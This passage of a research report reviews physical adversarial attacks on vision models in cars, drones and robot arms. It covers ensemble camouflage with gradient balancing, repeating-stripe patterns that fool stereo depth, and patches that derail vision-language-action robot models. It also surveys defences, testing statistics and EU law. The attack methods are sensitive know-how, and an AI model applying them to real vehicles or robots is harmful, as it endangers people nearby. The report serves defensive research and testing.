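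Tests on other tasks support this. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection*, Yu, Xu and Ghamisi (2026) attacked six models from three design families that compare satellite images from different dates. Attacks transferred directly from one model to another were considerably weaker than attacks that used the target's own weights. These results suggest that similar training data isn't enough for strong transfer, though it may be necessary.

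The cleanest evidence on retrained models comes from Gupta and colleagues, who trained ten copies of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 that differed only in the random numbers used in training. A single change optimised on 20 images worked about as well, or slightly less well, on copies not used to make it. Changes made directly to internal features usually failed on the other copies, and had some success only at the first layer tested.

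A maker who retrained the same design on the same data might therefore leave an image-based weakness in place. In digit experiments by Tramèr and colleagues, even training a network on adversarial examples moved its boundary only a little. The average gap between the two networks' boundaries grew from 0.32 to 0.63, which is still small compared with an attack of size 5.

A stop sign made to fool one copy of Faster R-CNN rarely fooled another copy that Wang and colleagues tested. The copies may have differed in training data or settings as well as in the random numbers used in training. A product update may change much more. McAfee's tape failed on a newer Mobileye system, but the camera, chip and software had all changed. Testing the same printed patterns on the same car before and after a software update would separate the effect of the software from that of the hardware.

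### Making a pattern on several models at once

An attacker who doesn't know the target's design can optimise one pattern against several surrogate models. As with averaging over viewpoints, details that help against only one model tend to cancel out. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* applies this method to camouflage covering a whole vehicle and examines which models to combine.

The researchers computed each candidate detector's gradient on the same images and measured the cosine similarity between every pair of gradients. They started with the least similar pair, then repeatedly added the model whose closest match in the group was least similar to it. This gave them YOLOv3, ConvNeXt, Swin-T and ViTDet.

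The patterns were optimized to reduce both the detectors' confidence in the vehicle and the strength of their internal features in the area it occupied. Reducing confidence mattered more, even on unseen models. Dropping that goal lowered the success rate by about 40 percentage points on unseen convolutional networks and 33 on unseen transformers, compared with about 13 and 15 points for dropping the feature goal.

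Combining models creates a new problem, because fooling each one may require opposite changes to the same part of the car. Suppose one model's gradient is ten times as long as another's and the two gradients point 120 degrees apart. A step along their sum fools the first model more and the second model less.

To prevent this, the researchers divided the car's texture into small squares and adjusted the gradients separately in each. If G is a matrix with one model's gradient in each column, they calculated

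GᵀG = VΣVᵀ, then G′ = √λ̄ · G V Σ^(−1/2) Vᵀ

The entries of GᵀG measure how strongly each pair of gradients aligns or conflicts. V holds the eigenvectors of GᵀG, Σ holds its eigenvalues, and λ̄ sets a common scale. The adjusted gradients in G′ are perpendicular and equally long, so no model dominates merely because its gradient is large. In the example, adding the two adjusted gradients with equal weight gives a step that improves the attack on both models. The researchers then gave more weight to models that were still detecting the car.

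They counted a success when a detector's confidence in the vehicle fell below 50 per cent. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Test | Four models used to make the pattern | Unseen convolutional networks | Unseen transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, gradients adjusted over the whole texture | 62.9 | 71.0 | 73.7 |
| Simulator, gradients adjusted in small squares | 76.8 | 82.1 | 80.0 |
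| Printed film on a 1:18-scale model car | 65.7 | 72.8 | 70.6 |

Unusually, the pattern did better on unseen models than on those used to make it. One possible reason is that the selection method tends to pick outlier models, which may be harder to fool. The drop of 9 to 11 points from simulation to the model car is smaller than for many printed attacks. However, the researchers do not report how many photographs these rates are based on.

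The variety of models mattered more than their number. The closely related Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN worked much less well together than combinations of different designs. Transfer improved as the number of models rose from two to four, but a fifth, RTMDet, added little because the others already covered most of its gradient directions. A lack of variety may also explain why Gupta and colleagues, whose networks all had the same design, saw no clear benefit from attacking up to seven at once.

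A single surrogate should resemble the likely target models. Camouflage made only on Swin-T, a transformer, transferred better to convolutional networks than camouflage made on YOLOv3, which is convolutional. Swin-T's gradients were on average closer to those of the target networks, so gradient similarity predicted transfer better than architecture type did.

Including a surrogate model that performs another task widened the camouflage's effect but weakened it against unseen detectors. With Swin-T and YOLOv3 as surrogates, the camouflage only slightly disrupted SAN, an unseen model that labels every pixel. SAN's overlap with the correct vehicle area fell from 84.4 to 80.4 per cent. With Swin-T and the pixel-labelling model KNet as surrogates, the overlap fell to 63.2 per cent.

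These results are good evidence that a varied set of surrogates improves transfer between public models. They are weaker evidence about attacks without access to the target model, because the "unseen" models belonged to the candidate pool whose gradients guided the selection. An attacker can't measure a private model's gradients, and must rely on it being similar to a model in the pool.

### Stripes that confuse stereo cameras

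A pattern can also work on many systems because of the geometry they share. Some cars, drones and robots measure distance with a stereo camera, which takes two pictures from slightly different positions. A nearby object shifts more between the two pictures than a distant one. This shift, in pixels, is called disparity, and the distance is

z = f · b / d

where f is the focal length in pixels, b the spacing between the cameras and d the disparity. With a focal length of 700 pixels and a spacing of 0.12 metres, a disparity of 8.4 pixels gives 84/8.4 = 10 metres.

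To find the disparity, the system has to match each point in the left picture with the same point in the right one. If the object has identical stripes that repeat every 8.4 pixels, each stripe matches its neighbours as well as it matches itself. A match that is one stripe off in one direction gives a disparity of 16.8 pixels and a distance of 5 metres. A match that is one stripe off in the other direction gives zero disparity, as if the object were infinitely far away.

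Moving closer to the object doesn't remove the ambiguity. At 5 metres, both the true disparity and the stripe spacing in the image have doubled, so the same wrong match gives 2.5 metres, again half the true distance.

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes tests of this weakness by Sara Rampazzi's team and two Japanese universities. Repeated patterns exposed the same basic fault in several sensors, classical matching algorithms and learned models. In a driving test, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system placed part of the vehicle closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. A small pattern could be enough to cause such an error if it was well placed.

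This route to transfer differs from those in the three theories. A classical algorithm has no learned features, so the attacker doesn't need a cue that it shares with a neural network. The two pictures are themselves consistent with more than one distance. The University of Florida announcement gives no success rates or trial counts for either kind of system, and the driving test used projected light rather than a printed object.

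Learned systems can resolve the ambiguity in different ways. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (Liu, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual steps. A network extracts features from both pictures, scores every possible disparity at each pixel, refines the scores using the surrounding image, and averages the disparities, weighted by their probability. The surroundings may reveal the correct match. If they don't, and the network gives equal probability to disparities of 8.4 and 16.8 pixels, the average is 12.6 pixels and the reported distance is 6.7 metres, where there is no surface.

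Liu and colleagues also compared repeated patterns with conventional optimised ones. They made patches by adjusting individual pixels, using one network at a time from a set of nine stereo networks trained on the driving dataset KITTI. Transfer was poor in 85 to 100 per cent of the 72 pairs of different networks, depending on which processing step was attacked. The simplest form of the shared-features theory does not easily explain this, since the networks had learned from the same driving data.

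They then searched, without using gradients, about 44,000 combinations of basic visual properties such as shape, repetition, texture and blur. The search converged on sharp patterns with repeated blocks and many gaps. These patterns transferred to networks that the pixel-level patches had failed to fool. On a ground vehicle with a stereo camera in poor light, they produced wrong disparities for more than 40 per cent of the pixels in the patch, while the pixel-level patches had almost no effect.

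*DepthVanish* (2025) found that leaving regular gaps between repeated textures made a patch much more effective, and optimised the gaps and textures together. The resulting patches fooled two learned stereo models and a commercial depth camera, Intel's RealSense.

The same error can occur without an attacker. In *Wrong depth estimation cased by repetitive patterns*, a post on camera maker Luxonis's forum, a user reports that robots' stereo cameras measured the grilles of a fridge and a door as much closer than they were.

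## Defences, testing and legal duties for deployed machines

A manufacturer can't know which surrogate model an attacker will use, so a defence has to work against patterns the manufacturer has never seen. Researchers have tried training models on altered images, masking parts of the picture, and checking a model's output against a second model, earlier frames or another sensor. They have tested most of these defences only on image files or in simulators.

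### Training on altered images

Adversarial training adds altered images to the training data with the correct answers, so that the model learns to ignore the changes. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, applied this idea to the image encoder of the robot-arm model OpenVLA. They had also designed EDPA, one of the patch attacks that Liu and colleagues later adapted to a tablecloth. Their program keeps optimising a patch against the encoder E while adjusting E to minimise

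a‖E(v) − E₀(v)‖² + (1 − a)‖E(v′) − E₀(v)‖²

E₀ is the original encoder, v is a camera picture, v′ is the same picture with the patch, and a is the weight of the first term. The first term keeps the features of clean pictures as they were, so the rest of the robot model needs no retraining. The second term pulls the features of patched pictures back towards those of clean ones. The table gives failure rates, in per cent, averaged across the four suites of the LIBERO simulator. UADA and UPA are older attacks that the encoder was not trained on.

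| Patch in view | Original encoder | Fine-tuned encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3 | 26.8 |
| Random noise | 46.7 | 27.2 |
| UPA | 97.4 | 61.4 |
| UADA | 97.4 | 78.3 |
| EDPA | 100.0 | 65.8 |

Fine-tuning almost eliminated the harm from random-noise patches and only slightly reduced performance in ordinary use, but the arm still failed about two thirds of the time with EDPA patches. The gap between the two kinds of patch shrank only from 53 to 39 points, so much of the benefit came from tolerating any unfamiliar patch. The main paper does not specify whether the researchers remade the patches for the fine-tuned encoder, as an attacker who knew of the defence would.

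The loss of accuracy on clean images can be much larger. In their 2026 study of road-scene models, Chen and colleagues modified Faster R-CNN with RobustDet, a related method that also adapts the network's filters to each image. The change raised average precision under attack from 0.2 to 6.2 but lowered it on clean images from 30.2 to 19.8. A car with this detector would miss more real objects every day in return for modest protection against a rare attack, although the researchers thought better tuning might reduce the loss.

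### Masking every place a patch could be

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch up to a given size can change the model's answer on a particular test image. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) obtained such a proof in *PatchCleanser* by covering parts of the image twice.

Suppose a picture of a stop sign is six columns wide, with a patch two columns wide somewhere in it. Five masks blank out columns 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5 and 5–6, so one of them always covers the patch completely. If the patch is in columns 5–6, and it makes the classifier label the picture a speed limit sign, the first four masks each leave some of the patch visible and the label stays wrong. The fifth mask covers the whole patch, and the classifier labels the picture a stop sign.

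A majority vote would give the wrong answer by four to one, so PatchCleanser checks each minority label by keeping its mask in place and adding every mask in turn. The fifth mask covers the patch, so all five results are "stop sign" and the program returns that label. If the patch also made the classifier report a give-way sign under the first mask, adding the fifth mask would cover the patch and change the answer to "stop sign". The program would then reject "give way" because the results disagree.

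The proof has one condition. On the picture without a patch, the classifier must give the correct label under every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself. The argument then has four steps:

- If all the single-mask labels agree, they are correct, because one of them comes from a picture without any visible patch.
- A wrong minority label can't pass the second round, because one of the added masks removes the patch and restores the correct label.
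- A correct minority label passes under the mask that covers the patch, because adding more masks can't bring the patch back.
- If no minority label passes, the majority label is correct. Otherwise the correct label would have been in the minority and passed.

With k masks there are k(k + 1)/2 pairs to check, or 15 in this example. Using fewer, larger masks saves time but makes the masked pictures harder to recognise. For example, three masks over columns 1–3, 3–5 and 4–6 would also cover every possible patch and need only six checks, but the first and last together hide the whole picture, so no classifier could meet the condition.

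On ImageNet, Xiang and colleagues reached 83.9 per cent accuracy on clean images and certified 62.1 per cent of images against a square patch covering 2 per cent of the picture. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the model and the defence. But certifying an image requires its correct label, so the 62.1 per cent figure describes a test set and does not guarantee a correct result on the next picture from a car's camera.

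Traffic signs are harder, because a mask can hide the one symbol that distinguishes a sign from others. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, tested PatchCleanser on German road signs with 36 masks, which make 666 pairs. It certified 4.8 per cent of images with an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier, and 60.0 per cent after they trained the classifier on images covered by the same pairs of masks.

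The retrained and defended classifier was 85.7 per cent accurate under digital patches, compared with 76.6 per cent for an ordinary, undefended one. On clean signs, accuracy fell from 99.2 to 93.7 per cent, raising errors from about 1 sign in 125 to 1 in 16. Certifying a single image took 666 runs of the classifier, although normal use needs fewer when the single-mask labels agree.

The certificates in these tests assume one patch that fits under one mask, so they don't apply to a poster over a whole sign, a wrapped car or a large tablecloth. They cover stickers spread across a sign only if the defender allows for several patches, a case Xiang and colleagues analyse separately. The proof also assumes that nothing outside the patch changes. This may not hold exactly with a real camera, because a brightly coloured patch can affect the white balance of the whole picture.

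### A certificate for robot movements

A robot arm's movements are continuous numbers, so predictions under different masks never match exactly. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) accepts a movement computed under one mask if adding any second mask changes it only slightly, judged by how much each pair of masks changes the movement in unattacked runs. It certifies a run only if every decision passes.

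The certificate shows that each movement stayed close to one the model would have produced with the patch masked out. To guarantee that the task succeeds, one must also assume that movements this close always complete it.

With the CertVLA defence, OpenVLA-OFT completed 94 per cent of simulated LIBERO tasks under patch attacks, all of them with a certificate. The older model π0 completed 83.5 per cent of tasks, and 61.75 per cent of all tasks were completed with a certificate. On a real arm, π0.5 attempted a pick-and-place task ten times in each of three conditions. It succeeded nine times without a patch, four times with a patch, and six times with both the patch and the defence, three of them certified. If the defence had no effect, a difference of at least two successes between the attacked and defended trials would arise by chance about two times in three, so the real-arm test is very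 weak evidence of a benefit.

### Comparing the outputs of two tasks

An agreement check looks for contradictions instead of trying to remove the pattern. In the August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, an object detector draws boxes and a segmentation model outlines objects in the same picture. A box and an outline match if they overlap by at least half and have the same label. The score is

C = 2ab / (a + b)

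where a is the share of the detector's objects that have a match and b the share of the segmentation model's. If the detector reports ten objects, the segmentation model eight, and six match, then a = 0.6, b = 0.75 and C = 0.67. A low score raises an alarm.

For the best pairs of models, a randomly chosen altered image scored lower than a randomly chosen clean one 99.9 per cent of the time. Surprisingly, these pairs had similar encoders. Attacks transferred easily between the two models in a pair, but made them report different false objects.

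The researchers also attacked both models at once while trying to make the models' outputs agree. The average score rose to 0.52, compared with 0.91 for clean images, and the check still ranked altered images below clean ones about 95 per cent of the time. That may not be enough for a car, because at 30 frames per second a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would produce 18 alarms a minute.

For a physical test, the researchers printed a stop sign using the ShapeShifter method and drove a test car towards it from 50 metres away. The sign fooled the detector at 25 and 20 metres, but the segmentation model still detected it. The check logged an alarm but did not send it to the driving software. The researchers had designed the sign to fool only the detector, and they do not report how many drives they made or how many false alarms the check raised.

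The score also averages over the whole picture, so it can miss an attack that hides one object. If the segmentation model finds 20 objects and the detector finds all of them except a stop sign, C is still 0.97, higher than the average for clean images. A check on individual signs would avoid this problem. Neither the score nor that check would help if a false sign fooled both models in the same way.

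### Checks across time

Trackers and a car's memory of signs already compare frames, but they can preserve a false detection as well as a true one. *RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead uses successive frames to keep a suspected patch covered while a robot arm moves.

RECLAIM measures the robot model's attention, which is how heavily the model weights each part of the picture. It looks for a region outside the robot's arm that holds attention over time, using the joint angles to calculate where the arm is. It then tries nine ways of covering the region, such as blurring it or filling it in from its surroundings. It scores each cover mainly on how much it reduces attention to the region, with a smaller bonus for making the next movement more certain. It keeps the best cover for up to 20 steps before testing it again alongside earlier choices.

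In the LIBERO simulator, the UADA patch reduced OpenVLA's success rate from 68.8 per cent to zero, and the RECLAIM defence raised it to 52.9 per cent. A version of RECLAIM without memory, which chose a new cover at every step, reached only 4.2 per cent. With 240 runs per condition, this is strong evidence that keeping the patch covered matters in the simulator.

RECLAIM also reduced success when harmless patches were in view, from 69.6 to 61.3 per cent with a shuffled version of the patch and from 67.9 to 59.2 per cent with a plain grey one. The average time per decision doubled to 0.55 seconds, with long pauses because each full check took 5.9 seconds. On a second robot model, NORA, success under attack rose only from 37.1 to 40.1 per cent. Zhu and colleagues used patches made in advance, so they did not test an attacker who designs a pattern to avoid attracting attention.

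A tracking drone could also compare changes in the size of the box around its target with its own movement. If it has flown 2 metres forward and the box has shrunk, the box may be wrong. But the box also shrinks when the person outruns the drone, so the drone needs another measure of distance to tell the two cases apart.

### A second kind of sensor

Radar and lidar, which uses laser light, measure distance from the signals an object reflects. Printing a pattern on the object doesn't change its shape, so these sensors could expose a false distance from a drone's tracker or a stereo camera. They are less useful for signs because, as Chen and colleagues point out, only a camera can read traffic signs and see the colour of traffic lights. A car would have to check a sign against a map instead.

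The machine also needs a rule for when its sensors disagree. If either sensor can trigger braking, a false object that only the camera sees still stops the car. If both must agree, an attacker can prevent braking by hiding a real object from the camera alone. In a survey of over 500 papers, Li and colleagues list the fragility of combined sensing among the field's overlooked problems. None of the tests on cars, drones and robot arms in earlier sections measured how much a second kind of sensor helps.

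The next table shows how far researchers tested each defence.

| Defence | Physical object | Moving machine | Attacker who knew of the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned encoder | No | Simulated arm | Not specified |
| RobustDet | No | No | Yes, on image files |
| PatchCleanser, including traffic signs | No | No | Proof for any patch within the size limit |
| CertVLA | Yes | Real arm | Proof that movements stay consistent |
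| Agreement check | One printed sign | Test car | Yes, on image files |
| RECLAIM | No | Simulated arm | No |

### Why secrecy and updates are weak defences

Keeping a model secret makes an attack harder. Most of the altered signs in the four-car tests failed, and the attackers had no way to see why. But the DiffSign posters and the FlyTrap umbrella fooled commercial products whose models the attackers could not access, and anyone who buys a product can experiment on it.

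Keeping only part of the model secret gives less protection. EDPA needs the weights of the encoders that turn the picture and the instruction into features, but not those of the main language model. It still raised average failure rates from 2.8 to 64.8 per cent on OpenVLA-OFT and from 14.7 to 46.1 per cent on π0. Many robot makers start from public encoders, so an attacker may already have one similar to the secret encoder. Xu and colleagues also found that their patches for three robot models all resembled a robot arm. The researchers suspect that the encoders had become too sensitive to the arm, which appears in nearly every training picture. An attacker could guess at such a weakness without having any of the weights.

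A new camera or software version can stop a pattern from working without being robust itself, because the pattern may have relied on details of the old version. In tests by Phan and colleagues, most changes made for one image processor worked much less well on another, but changes made for each processor fooled the classifier behind it. The newer Mobileye camera that resisted McAfee's tape may likewise be vulnerable to changes made for it. An update could also make a machine vulnerable to a pattern that used to fail.

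### What a sound test needs

A manufacturer should test each major version of the product against newly made patterns as well as the old ones. It should also test several cameras and trained copies of the model, because a pattern may fail on one combination of camera and model by chance. Whoever makes the patterns should know how the defence works.

Each condition needs the unaltered object, a plain covering of the same size and several random patterns as controls, because a plain cloth or random patch can cause many failures by itself, as it did in the robot-arm tests. Testers can use the same controls, without an attack, to measure the defence's side effects, such as false alarms, slower decisions and tasks it disrupts.

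The main result should be the outcome of a closed-loop test, such as whether the car stopped or the arm finished its task. Frame-by-frame detections then help explain that outcome. If a defence raises alarms, the test also has to include how the machine responds to them, since braking hard at every alarm could be dangerous too.

Small tests can't show that failures are rare. If a machine fails with probability p in each independent run, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for small p gives the rule of three:

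p ≈ 3/n

With 95 per cent confidence, 30 runs without a failure rule out failure rates above about 10 per cent, and 300 rule out rates above about 1 per cent. The approximation behind these figures is poor for very few runs. For three runs without a failure, it gives an upper limit of 100 per cent, but even the exact limit is 63 per cent, as in the four-car tests.

Comparing two conditions takes more runs. Researchers would need about 100 trials in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement from 40 to 60 per cent, the difference seen in the CertVLA arm test. The trials must be separate, because 300 frames from one drive share the same print, weather and route, and so provide far less evidence than 300 drives.

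### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act is the most explicit of the rules considered here. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk AI systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Their security measures must address, "where appropriate", inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes, and the article names adversarial examples. It sets no minimum success rate and prescribes no test, with physical objects or otherwise. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in these provisions and aim to inform the standards for implementing them.

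These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed fields such as biometrics and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into certain regulated products.

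Robot arms will follow a different route because the amendment moved machinery to Section B of the Act's first annex. Only certain provisions of the Act apply directly to products in that section, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) says that the EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and that the Commission must add requirements reflecting those of the AI Act by 2 August 2028. Until then, manufacturers must meet the regulation's general health and safety requirements. The regulation also covers software that acts as a safety component, according to IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes*. This could include a vision system that stops an arm when a person comes near.

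EU approval rules for cars are also in Section B, so Article 15 does not apply to cars directly. UN Regulation No. 155, adopted in 2020, requires carmakers in countries that apply it to manage cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life. Before approval, they must assess the risks to each vehicle type and test whether their security measures work. The regulation as adopted largely leaves the choice of tests to the manufacturer and does not require tests with altered signs or road markings.

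None of these rules specifically requires a test with a printed sign, patch or other altered object. The new machinery requirements and the standards under Article 15 could still add such a test.
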